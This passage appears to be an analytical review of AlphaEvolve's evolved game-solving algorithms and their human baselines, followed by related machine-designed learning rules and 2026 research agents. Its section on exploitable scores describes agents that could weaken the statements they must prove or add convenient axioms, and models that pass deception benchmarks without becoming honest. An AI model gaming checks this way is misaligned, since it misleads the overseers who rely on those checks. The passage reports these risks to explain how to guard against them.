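PM-PSRO may benefit from a similar trade-off. Because it keeps every strategy that has earned more than the average, its mix is often broader than an equilibrium. In the example with fixed payoffs, the new best response would have to do well against both A and B, not just A. A broader mix may also be harder to exploit with strategies not yet in the population.

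PM-PSRO and the regret matching baseline differ mainly in which average they subtract, so comparing them helps test this idea. If PM-PSRO does better despite taking fewer steps, how it differs from regret matching is probably helping. The random games provide such a comparison.

### The test on random games

In the random games on which SHOR-PSRO beat every baseline, three to five players each pick one of 20 to 100 actions at the same time. Li and colleagues drew the payoffs from either a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 or a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. For each outcome, they then subtracted the players' average payoff from each player's payoff.

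They used six combinations of players and actions. Every run starts with one random action per player and adds one exact best response per iteration. It has as many iterations as there are actions, so the population can in principle grow to include every action.

Like SHOR-PSRO, PM-PSRO reached lower exploitability than all the baselines, including regret matching, in all six combinations and with both distributions. The baselines typically stopped improving before the halfway point, while the two new methods kept improving.

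PM-PSRO was slower than SHOR-PSRO for about the first five iterations. By the middle of the run it had caught up or moved ahead in the larger games, such as those with three players and 100 actions. Li and colleagues say it started slowly because the totals need several iterations to build up. This does not fit their published code, which resets the totals to zero in every PSRO iteration and then runs at least 1,000 inner steps. Another possible reason is that SHOR-PSRO's early settings spread the training mix more widely.

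The results are interquartile means of exploitability across the 1,000 games in each setting, with 95% confidence intervals. Li and colleagues calculated the intervals by drawing 50,000 new samples from the completed runs and measuring how much the mean varied. For most of each run, the intervals are narrower than the lines on the graphs, so the lead is very unlikely to be due to the particular games drawn. But the intervals only cover games generated in the same way. A game with many similar strategies or a few very bad ones could give a different result.

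Li and colleagues left out two-player games because they expected the Nash rule to win trivially. It probably would by the end of a long run, when the population contains all the strategies an equilibrium needs. Its advantage is less certain earlier, because the linear program solves only the current meta-game. Fifteen of the 18 games in the main comparison have two players, and SHOR-PSRO came first on at least nine of them against competitors that included the Nash rule. Random two-player games would also have been a useful test of PM-PSRO's inner loop, because they make its distance from an exact equilibrium easy to measure.

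## How far the claim of beating human designs holds

Li and colleagues submitted the first version of their paper on 18 February 2026 and had softened its main claim in a revised version by May. The revised version still uses the word "superior" for the two algorithms that people simplified.

| Subject | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| VAD-CFR | Has "novel, non-intuitive mechanisms" that "outperform state-of-the-art baselines" | "Consistently competitive" with the best human designs |
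| SHOR-PSRO | Shows "superior empirical convergence" compared with standard meta-solvers | "Consistently competitive" with the best human designs |
| WOP-CFR and PM-PSRO | Not included | Do better than the evolved algorithms on new games |
| Who does the work | AlphaEvolve finds algorithms automatically | The language model proposes combinations, and people test and simplify them |

A likely reason for the change is the removal tests, which showed that several mechanisms featured in the first version do little on new games. The scores don't explain it. VAD-CFR matched or beat the best human design on 91% of the games in the first version and came first on 83% in the revised one. For SHOR-PSRO, the figures are 73% and 67%.

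If anything, "consistently competitive" understates VAD-CFR's record. On each game, it is compared with the best of seven human designs, and the best one differs from game to game. Someone with a new game has to choose an algorithm beforehand. With one set of constants, VAD-CFR would have been the right choice among these eight algorithms on 15 of the 18 games, for a run of 1,000 iterations.

The claim for the simplified algorithms looks more generous. WOP-CFR came first on 14 games and PM-PSRO on 12, so neither came first more often than the algorithm it came from. On the held-out games, exploitability is only 24% lower for WOP-CFR and 13% lower for PM-PSRO.

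News coverage was based on the first version of the paper. The gentic.news article appeared six days after the paper, too early to reflect the revision. MarkTechPost published *Google DeepMind's Research Lets an LLM Rewrite Its Own Game Theory Algorithms*, and the rest of its headline claims a win over the experts. MarkTechPost also credits the team with proposing AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind had introduced in 2025, and describes the agent as a replacement for manual design. In the revised version, Li and colleagues conclude that the search works best as a source of proposals for human researchers.

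### The choice of human baselines

AlphaEvolve scored every candidate at exactly iteration 1,000, the same point used for the final comparison. Brown and Sandholm, and Xu and colleagues, had tested their designs on much longer runs. Among the human baselines, only HS-PCFR+(30) adapts to a known run length.

The choice of games is less one-sided. Leduc poker, Goofspiel and Liar's Dice are standard tests, so human designers had also tested their algorithms on them. Battleship favours the human designs, because Farina et al. and Xu et al. had used it in their experiments and AlphaEvolve had not. The three games with more than two players favour VAD-CFR, because people developed the baselines for two-player zero-sum games, while AlphaEvolve's training set included three-player Kuhn poker.

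Li and colleagues describe no attempt to retune the human designs on the four training games. Testing ten values for each of Discounted CFR's three exponents would mean running 1,000 programs, fewer than AlphaEvolve usually tries, and would not need a language model. If the retuned algorithm did as well as VAD-CFR, the lead would come mostly from fitting constants to these games and this run length rather than from the new rules.

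The comparison also leaves out a strong competitor, the scheduled version of Discounted CFR. On Leduc poker and six-sided Liar's Dice, two of the 18 games, that version did far better than HS-PCFR+(30), which the comparison does include. VAD-CFR only matched the unscheduled version of Discounted CFR on six-sided Liar's Dice, so the scheduled one might well have come first in that game.

"State-of-the-art" is still a reasonable description of most of the CFR baselines, but not of the older PSRO ones.

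### Adding the delay to a human design

Leaving the first 500 iterations out of the average improves VAD-CFR's results on new games more than any other part that Li and colleagues tested. A human-designed algorithm could delay its averaging in the same way with one extra line of code. Its gain would depend partly on how much weight it currently gives those iterations.

| Human design | Share of the average from the first 500 of 1,000 iterations |
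|---|---|
| CFR | 50% |
| CFR+ and Linear CFR | 25% |
| Discounted CFR and Predictive CFR+ | 12.5% |
| Discounted Predictive CFR+ | 1.6% |
| HS-PCFR+(30) | Less than 0.0001% |

The delay would make almost no difference to HS-PCFR+(30), which already ignores the first half of the run. In games where HS-PCFR+(30) came closest to VAD-CFR, VAD-CFR's lead must therefore come from something else. Discounted CFR could gain much more from the delay, because early strategies make up the same share of its average as they would of VAD-CFR's without the delay. Discounted CFR also tends to be among the strongest human designs on poker.

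The published removal test can't show whether the delay explains VAD-CFR's lead over the human designs, because it only compares VAD-CFR with a version that lacks the delay. That version might still beat the human designs. Discounted CFR might also gain less from the delay than VAD-CFR does, if Discounted CFR's own late strategies are worse.

Two extra curves on each graph would answer both questions: VAD-CFR without the delay and Discounted CFR with it.

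### Shorter and longer runs

The ranking does not hold for runs of up to 500 iterations, because VAD-CFR and WOP-CFR do not yet have an average strategy to return. Runs this short are common in practice.

Much longer runs could also change the ranking. When regrets are small, VAD-CFR weights iteration t by about t², so in a run of 10,000 iterations, the strategies from iterations 501 to 1,000 make up about 0.09% of the average. If those strategies keep exploitability high, running 10,000 iterations instead of 1,000 lowers it by a factor of at most about 1,100, however good the later strategies become.

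If HS-PCFR+(30) were set for a run of 10,000 iterations, it would give the first 1,000 less than 10⁻²⁰ of the total weight. In a game such as Battleship, where its exploitability was still falling exponentially at the end of a 1,000-iteration run, it could overtake VAD-CFR by a wide margin. This prediction is based only on the weights, because the published curves stop at iteration 1,000.

### Running time

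Li and colleagues report no running times. The omission matters more for SHOR-PSRO, with its long inner loops, than for VAD-CFR.

Differences between implementations can matter even more. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) rewrites CFR as a series of linear algebra operations, which a graphics processor can carry out for many parts of the game at once. This implementation was up to four orders of magnitude faster than those in OpenSpiel, the library that supplied the games for the AlphaEvolve experiments.

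At that speed, a program could complete 10,000 iterations in the time OpenSpiel takes for one. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the exploitability of CFR+, which uses an update rule from 2014, tends in practice to fall in proportion to the inverse of the number of iterations. Where that holds, the faster program would reach an exploitability up to 10,000 times lower in the same time. Anyone choosing between algorithms for a real task therefore needs to know whether each one suits such hardware.

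Kim and Sandholm describe how to apply their method to CFR+, Discounted CFR and the predictive variants. Their method should also work for WOP-CFR, because WOP-CFR updates each information set using only the numbers stored there and the iteration number. VAD-CFR is harder to convert because its volatility average appears to pass from one information set to the next in the order the solver visits them. A program that updated all the information sets at once would need a different volatility rule. Volatility tracking adds little on new games, so the easiest solution is to leave it out.

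### The researchers' own list of limits

The revised version ends with six limits. Li and colleagues offer at least a partial reply to most of them.

| Limit | Reply |
|---|---|
| The algorithms come from a single AlphaEvolve run | Each simplified part makes sense independently of that run |
| Most held-out games belong to the training families | Graphs for Blotto and Battleship, and a test of the PSRO methods on random games |
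| People decided which parts to keep | This is how they think researchers should use such a search |
| No proof of convergence | WOP-CFR takes its ideas from Discounted CFR and Predictive CFR+ |
| Only tabular baselines, which store separate numbers for every information set | The claim extends only to the baselines tested |
| Fewer than 350,000 information sets, one language model and one prompt design | None |

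The parts of WOP-CFR make sense on their own largely because people had already invented most of them, so the reply about the single run weakens the case for a discovery. Their familiarity does make the simplified algorithm more trustworthy, since its success is less likely to be a fluke of one search. But the reply leaves open how often AlphaEvolve would find this combination, or one as good, in ten runs. That matters to a laboratory deciding whether to pay for such a search, though not to a user who only wants a fast solver.

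The evidence on new game families is better for the PSRO algorithms than for the CFR ones. SHOR-PSRO and PM-PSRO beat their baselines on thousands of random games that have no cards or dice. VAD-CFR and WOP-CFR have no comparable test, although random games with hidden information would be easy to generate. Outside the training families, the evidence for them comes from one version of Blotto and two of Battleship.

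Those three games are also very simple. In the Blotto game, each player has 66 ways to divide 10 units among three battlefields. Each player has only one information set, so CFR reduces to regret matching on a 66-by-66 table. The Battleship boards measure two squares by two and three by two, with three shots and one ship of length two. Success on these games is weak evidence of performance in games with long sequences of decisions.

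The lack of a convergence proof matters less for WOP-CFR than for PM-PSRO. WOP-CFR is close to algorithms that provably converge, and human designers also use exponents that their proofs don't cover. PM-PSRO has a known failure, because its inner loop can settle away from equilibrium in a game with fixed payoffs.

The six limits do not include run length, running time or the baselines' settings. These three are more directly relevant to whether the algorithms beat human designs than the choice of language model is, and experiments on the same 18 games could address all of them.

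### From small games to full-size poker

The largest game in the comparison, five-card Goofspiel, has 347,810 information sets with about two actions each. CFR stores two numbers per action, so storing them all takes about 12 megabytes. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. That is nearly a trillion times the Goofspiel figure, though a state isn't quite the same as an information set.

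Tabular methods can work even in large games, since CFR+ essentially solved limit hold'em. Each iteration in a game that size takes a lot of computing, so an update rule that reached the same exploitability in half the iterations would save a great deal of it. WOP-CFR could in principle run on the same kind of system, but only an experiment would show whether its constants suit a game with several betting rounds and a full deck.

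Most programs for very large games estimate regrets from random samples of the deals. These estimates may be right on average but badly wrong in any one iteration, and two of VAD-CFR's rules look unsuited to such errors. The boost for positive regrets would give actions more probability just because their estimates are noisier. The volatility estimate would also rise, because sampling noise affects it in the same way as a real change in the game.

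WOP-CFR drops both rules but still discounts negative regret quickly. If an action is worse than the current strategy by 0.1 in every iteration, its total regret is about −0.15 near iteration 1,000. Only a third of that, −0.05, carries over to the next iteration, so a single estimate above +0.05 would make the total positive and bring the action back into use. In the original CFR, the total would be around −100, and one lucky sample would not bring the action back.

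A short memory helps when regrets are exact, because an action that suddenly looks good usually is good. CFR+ discards negative regret even faster, so WOP-CFR is no worse than an established human design in this respect. But the good results on small games cannot show how much the short memory would hurt performance when the estimates are noisy.

### Neural networks

Neural networks add another source of error. A neural version of CFR replaces the table of regrets with a network that predicts them from a description of the player's situation. What the network learns about one situation carries over to similar ones, which makes very large games feasible, but an update for one information set can also disturb the predictions for others.

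Neural versions of Discounted CFR and Predictive CFR appeared in November 2025, before AlphaEvolve's algorithms, so researchers can carry discounting and prediction over from tables to networks. WOP-CFR uses both, so a neural version is plausible. The averaging delay would be easy to include, because a program that trains a network to imitate the average strategy could leave the early strategies out of the training data. The exponent of 1.5 might be riskier, since it enlarges the differences between predicted regrets, including differences that come only from prediction errors.

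Rudolph's comparison gives little reason to expect the gains to survive, since neural methods based on CFR did not outperform generic policy gradient methods. The study's hypothesis came from magnetic mirror descent, a policy gradient method that had already competed well with CFR on small games.

These results don't test any of the four new algorithms, and a better update rule might improve neural CFR enough to change the ranking. But they show that a family of algorithms can outperform others when it uses small tables and still fall behind when neural networks replace the tables.

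### Later use and newer human methods

Other researchers can check the results, because the revised version prints the code of all four algorithms and the games are in a public library. WOP-CFR's three classes take fewer than 30 lines of code.

At least one later paper, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), cites the work. But as of early December 2026, no paper on arXiv appears to use VAD-CFR, SHOR-PSRO, WOP-CFR or PM-PSRO as a baseline. This is not unusual for a method less than a year old, but it means the ranking still depends on experiments by the team that produced the algorithms.

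People have meanwhile continued to design new methods. Li and Huang's October 2026 paper cites, among other works, a parameter-free regret matching algorithm and a method that speeds up game solving with unequal step sizes. No direct comparison between these methods and the evolved algorithms is available. Comparing a parameter-free algorithm with VAD-CFR would be especially interesting because VAD-CFR has sixteen constants.

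For PSRO, Papadaki's Virtual Double Oracle (November 2026) improves a step that AlphaEvolve's algorithms leave unchanged. When a new strategy joins the population, earlier methods of this type reset the weights to equal values and learn them again. Virtual Double Oracle instead gives the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start.

This takes very little computation in a two-player game, because a strategy's expected payoff is linear in the opponent's mix. If the opponent used the mixes y₁ to y_T in the first T rounds, and ȳ is their average, then for any strategy k

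Σₜ u(k, yₜ) = T × u(k, ȳ)

The left side is everything k would have earned over the whole history. The right side needs only one calculation, against the average mix. The bound for Online Double Oracle, the earlier method, is of order √(k ln k/T), where k now stands for the size of the larger population. Virtual Double Oracle's bound has no logarithm, which makes it about half as large with 100 strategies, ignoring the constants in the two bounds.

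PM-PSRO could use the same shortcut in two-player games. It starts its totals from zero in every PSRO iteration and takes about 199,000 inner steps over a run of 100 iterations. Its totals are plain sums of payoffs minus the population average, so the identity would give a new strategy's total directly, and PM-PSRO could continue from where it had stopped. SHOR-PSRO could not do this exactly, because it rescales the values at each step and raises negative totals to zero.

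## Other learning algorithms designed by machines

In 2022, a computer search that didn't use a language model produced a competitive version of CFR. Two later projects trained neural networks to speed up regret minimization. Each has the same two levels as the AlphaEvolve experiments, with an outer search that changes the algorithm and an inner run on small games that tests how well it works.

### AutoCFR

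*AutoCFR* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) evolved CFR variants through random edits. It represented each algorithm as a graph of at most 30 mathematical operations. The graph's inputs include the current strategy, the accumulated regrets and the iteration number, and its outputs are the next strategy and the updated totals. The search could therefore change the same three rules that AlphaEvolve later rewrote.

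The population held 300 programs and started from CFR, CFR+, Linear CFR and Discounted CFR. In each round, the search drew 25 programs and made a new one from the best of them by replacing one randomly chosen operation. Such an edit can easily produce nonsense, so every new program first had to pass some quick checks. It had to return valid probabilities on 100 random inputs, and its score on Kuhn poker had to match the top quarter of the population. The search got through about 10,000 algorithms in eight hours on 250 processor cores, or roughly 12 core-minutes per algorithm.

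The score for an algorithm A on one game was

score = min( S, (log E_CFR − log E_A) / (log E_CFR − log E_DCFR) )

where E is the exploitability after a fixed number of iterations and S is a cap. The original CFR scores 0 and Discounted CFR scores 1. Because of the logarithms, a game with large exploitabilities does not drown out the others, as it can in AlphaEvolve's average score. The cap limits how much an algorithm can gain by being extremely precise on a single game.

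The search produced DCFR+, which uses ordinary regret matching and accumulates regret as

Rᵗ = max(Rᵗ⁻¹ × (t − 1)^1.5 / ((t − 1)^1.5 + 1.5) + rᵗ, 0)

To compute the average strategy, it multiplies the running total by (t − 1)/t at each iteration t, then adds the current strategy with weight t³. After T iterations, these factors have multiplied the contribution of iteration k by k/T, so its weight is proportional to k⁴.

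DCFR+ combines the floor of CFR+ with the discounting of Discounted CFR. Brown and Sandholm had tried combining the two, with poor results. On a two-action game with one enormous possible payoff, DCFR+ needed 540 iterations to get close to equilibrium, compared with 1,217 for Discounted CFR and 10,001 for CFR+.

In 2024 the same research group added prediction to this kind of rule and got Discounted Predictive CFR+. That algorithm is one of the seven "human" designs compared with VAD-CFR, so at least one of the human baselines is partly based on an earlier machine search.

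AutoCFR also provided early evidence that algorithms found with a small training set can generalise poorly. The main search used eight games, four of them tiny payoff tables designed to be awkward. When the researchers left those four out, the winning algorithm did better on Kuhn poker, a training game, but its exploitability on the test games was 2 to 4.5 times as high. Li and colleagues also trained on four games, none of them designed to be awkward in this way.

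### Neural networks that adjust regret minimization

*Dynamic Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) kept the formulas of Discounted CFR and trained a small neural network to choose its three exponents during a run. The network receives the share of iterations completed and a measure of the current exploitability. It returns the exponents and the number of iterations to keep them for.

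The researchers trained the network by making 100 randomly altered copies of it in each round, running every copy on four small games and moving the network towards the copies that had done best. After 1,000 rounds, they tested it on eight larger games, where its exploitability was on average 42% lower than Discounted CFR's. They also proved that the algorithm converges for any exponents within certain ranges, so the guarantee does not depend on what the network has learned.

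In every plotted game, the network raised α and lowered β and γ as the run went on. The learned exponent for negative regret was also below zero, as in VAD-CFR. The straight-line schedules of Zhang and colleagues move α, β and γ in the same directions without a network, so people had already replaced one machine-designed CFR variant with something much simpler about two years before WOP-CFR.

Sychrovský, Šustr and colleagues (2023), in *Learning not to Regret*, gave the network more control. (Marc Lanctot worked on this paper as well as on the AlphaEvolve one.) They aimed at a family of similar games, such as the last betting round of no-limit hold'em with different shared cards, and trained two kinds of network by gradient descent:

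- One outputs the next strategy directly. Nothing guarantees that its regret will shrink.
- The other outputs only a forecast of the next regret, and regret matching does the rest. If the forecasts stay within fixed limits, the average regret still shrinks on the order of 1/√T, however bad they are.

On the poker family, plain regret matching took 615 steps to bring exploitability down to 0.02, while the first network took 157 and the second 118. Each step was slow because it involved solving the rest of the hand, so taking fewer steps also saved time. Regret matching would have needed about 26 minutes to get as far as the forecasting network got in one minute. Training took two days.

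The researchers then tested networks trained on variants of rock-paper-scissors in random three-by-three games. The network that chose strategies directly did much worse there, but the forecasting network still beat regret matching.

Two papers from 2025 extend this work. The networks in *Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization* combine information from all the information sets in a game. VAD-CFR's volatility average also seems to carry information from one information set to the next, though probably by accident. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* deals with games in which low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. It trains a network to reduce the statistical dependence between the players' choices, because a coarse correlated equilibrium without that dependence is also a Nash equilibrium. AlphaEvolve's score had no term for this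 dependence, so its search could only favour programs that happened to do well in three-player Kuhn poker.

### What the language model added

| Search | What it could change | How it made changes | Games used for scoring | Proof of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCFR | Up to 30 operations from a fixed list | Random replacement of one operation | 8 | No |
| Dynamic Discounted CFR | Three exponents | Random changes to a network | 4 | Yes |
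| *Learning not to Regret* | The strategy or a forecast of regret | Gradient descent | Random games from one family | For the forecasting network |
| AlphaEvolve (VAD-CFR) | Any Python code in three classes | Edits by a language model | 4 | No |

According to Li and colleagues, earlier searches either had a fairly narrow space of algorithms to explore or produced neural networks that are hard to interpret. AlphaEvolve avoids both problems. In a single reply, its language model can write code that creates a variable, updates it in every iteration and uses it in several formulas. An AutoCFR program has no memory apart from the usual totals, so it could not contain VAD-CFR's moving average.

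But people later removed that moving average. WOP-CFR needs only the latest regrets, the accumulated totals and the iteration number, all of which AutoCFR's programs could use. The 30 operations were already enough to express Discounted CFR, which treats positive and negative regret separately. They may well be enough for WOP-CFR too, or come close. If so, the wider search space mostly supplied the parts that did not help on new games, and the language model's main advantage was in guiding the search toward promising algorithms.

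AutoCFR's results suggest how valuable that knowledge is. Its search reached a score of 1.15 when it started from the human algorithms, but only about 0.5, halfway between CFR and Discounted CFR, when it started from random programs. A language model trained on the literature can draw on the human algorithms whatever program it starts from.

None of this shows that AlphaEvolve's search is better than older searches, because Li and colleagues compared VAD-CFR only with the seven designs they class as human. They left out DCFR+ and Dynamic Discounted CFR, although the code for both is public and adding them to the 18-game test would take little work.

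### Optimizers and reinforcement learning rules

Outside games, people have used similar searches to find ways of training neural networks. AutoML-Zero, which Real, Liang and colleagues published in 2020, started from empty programs and basic mathematical operations, and scored programs by how accurately they classified small images after training. The search rediscovered two-layer neural networks and the standard way of training them, but it did not produce a better method than people were already using. The result shows that such a search can work without starting from human algorithms.

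Lion, which Chen, Liang and colleagues published in 2023, was more practical. It is an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. A gradient gives the direction in which each weight should move. The researchers evolved short programs, scored them on small training tasks and tried the promising ones on larger tasks. They then simplified the winner by hand. With its usual settings, Lion moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of

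0.9 × m + 0.1 × g

where g is the latest gradient and m is a running average of earlier ones. It then updates the average to 0.99 × m + 0.01 × g. The latest gradient makes up 10% of the step but only 1% of the stored average, so it gets extra weight once, much like the latest regret in a predictive CFR algorithm. Lion stores one average per weight, whereas the widely used optimizer Adam stores two, so it needs less memory.

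In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes using a neural network to determine what a learning agent should change after each stretch of experience. The researchers used 57 Atari video games to adjust this network so that the agents learning from it earned more reward. The search used about 600 million steps of play per game.

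The resulting rule had an interquartile mean score of 13.86 on those games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. It beat every existing rule on this benchmark, including the one used by DeepMind's own MuZero. It also did well on benchmarks that were not used in the search, which matters more because the 57 games were its training set. The rule is a neural network, so unlike Lion it cannot be simplified to two lines.

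### AlphaEvolve's contributions to AI systems

AlphaEvolve has also directly improved the systems that train and run language models. In 2025 it found a better way to split large matrix multiplications, which made them 23% faster on average than the engineers' rules had. This cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Judging from these two figures, the multiplications took up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also made a GPU routine for attention, a central operation in language models, 32% faster.

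AlphaEvolve also obtained one of its mathematical results by designing a learning method. It rewrote a gradient-based procedure that searches for ways to multiply matrices, changing the optimizer, starting weights and loss function (Google DeepMind, 2025). The new procedure found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the previous best, which came from Strassen's 1969 method.

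Google DeepMind makes larger claims in its May 2026 review. It reports that a circuit AlphaEvolve proposed is now part of the company's next AI chips, and that the agent took two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. It also reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest networks of the type used in language models, while also improving the model.

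Speed is easy to score because a program can run the old and new code, check that the outputs match and time both. However, the review covers only successes, so it can't be used to estimate how often such a search fails or how much it costs.

### Research agents in 2026

The newest systems do more of the work around the search. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods and training data, and public benchmarks measured the behaviour. The agents also had to keep the models' general ability largely intact.

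The best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting the agents with human ideas did not improve their results, whereas AutoCFR had depended heavily on its human starting points.

Google DeepMind's most recent project of this kind checks programs with proofs instead of test runs. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) had teams of Gemini 4 agents design programs for quantum computers. Existing machines are too small to run most of these programs, and ordinary computers can't simulate them. The researchers therefore used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to specify what each program must do and how to count the resources it uses. The agents had to write the program and prove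 that it was correct and what resources it used. Teams shared results and failed approaches on a wiki and criticised one another's ideas at scheduled conferences.

The cost is the number of quantum bits multiplied by the number of T gates, an expensive type of operation. The agents reduced it as follows:

| Problem | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| Computing an arcsine to high accuracy | More than 290 times |
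| How fusion fuel slows down fast particles | 11.8 times |
| Movement of a molecule after absorbing light | 8.2 times |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down drugs | 2.5 times |

The largest reduction was for the arcsine circuits, and most of it came from ordinary testing. The agents first searched among circuits that a normal computer can check in seconds, and cut the cost from more than 108 million to 415,000. They then moved on to circuits that needed a proof, which cut it by another 11%. For the fusion problem, which needed proofs throughout, the main idea was a physical one, to describe the electrons by position instead of momentum so that the program could use the fact that at most two electrons can occupy the same grid point.

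### Scores that a search can exploit

Each of these searches had an automatic score that was practical to compute many times. Research questions without such a score are largely missing from the list. The successes are therefore weak evidence of how well machines would decide, for example, what a good equilibrium concept is or which games are worth solving.

A search also improves whatever the score measures, which may differ from what people want. This was fairly harmless in the game work, where some of the code fitted the four training games and did little in others. Agents that can edit files have more ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Shirobokov and colleagues warn that theirs could weaken the statement to be proved, alter a definition or add a convenient axiom. They froze the specification before each run and used a separate program to check every submission against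 it. People then had to check only that the specification matched what they intended.

The alignment work can't use a safeguard of that kind, because nobody has a formal definition of honesty. A model could learn to pass a deception benchmark without becoming more honest. Tests on another benchmark and in long conversations make this less likely, but a model could learn to pass those in the same way.

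Requiring a proof that each program approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games would help screen game-solving algorithms. PM-PSRO's inner loop would fail this test because the simple example with three fixed payoffs is a counterexample, and VAD-CFR would need a proof that nobody has yet found. AlphaEvolve has already contributed to proofs in other work. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes how it found small finite structures that, inserted into an existing argument, gave new theorems about how hard certain problems are to approximate.

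A proof would be a poor measure of a game-solving algorithm's speed, because the proven bounds for CFR are far too loose. Proofs work better for quantum programs, where the measure that matters is the exact number of operations a program uses, which a proof can establish. A search for game-solving algorithms that rewarded low bounds would have rejected CFR+, which is faster than CFR but has a worse bound. A sensible search would use proofs to reject programs that can fail and experiments to rank the rest.

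### Two readings of the game result

The result could be an early case of AI improving AI. A language model wrote learning algorithms that performed best on most of the test games, after specialists had spent nearly two decades refining the same few lines. AlphaEvolve has also shortened the training of Gemini, the model it runs on, which has slightly sped up the production of its own successors.

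The game algorithms are not part of that loop, because nobody trains Gemini with CFR. A better CFR variant therefore doesn't make the next language model better at writing code. The part of AlphaEvolve's work that does feed back into Gemini's training saved only 1% of the training time.

Li and colleagues take a more modest view, in which the search proposes combinations and people work out which parts are worth keeping. The history of CFR supports this view. AutoCFR found a good variant through random edits, and its inventors developed the idea further. In another case, people reduced a trained network to three straight lines. Both times, a machine searched a space that people had defined, and people made the result more useful.

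This describes the 2025 experiment well, but it's less convincing about what people will need to do in future. Much of the simplification was routine work that an agent could do today, such as switching off one part, rerunning the games, and keeping the part if the results got worse. It took more insight to recognise that PM-PSRO's subtraction is a known operation from evolutionary game theory, although the subtraction was already in the evolved code.

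The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is several generations old. A useful repeat would give a current model the same seed programs and training games, let it run its own removal tests on a second set of games, and reserve a third set for the final comparison. If this produced an algorithm as short as WOP-CFR and at least as good, the argument that the process needs a person in the middle would be much weaker, although people would still have chosen the games and the score.
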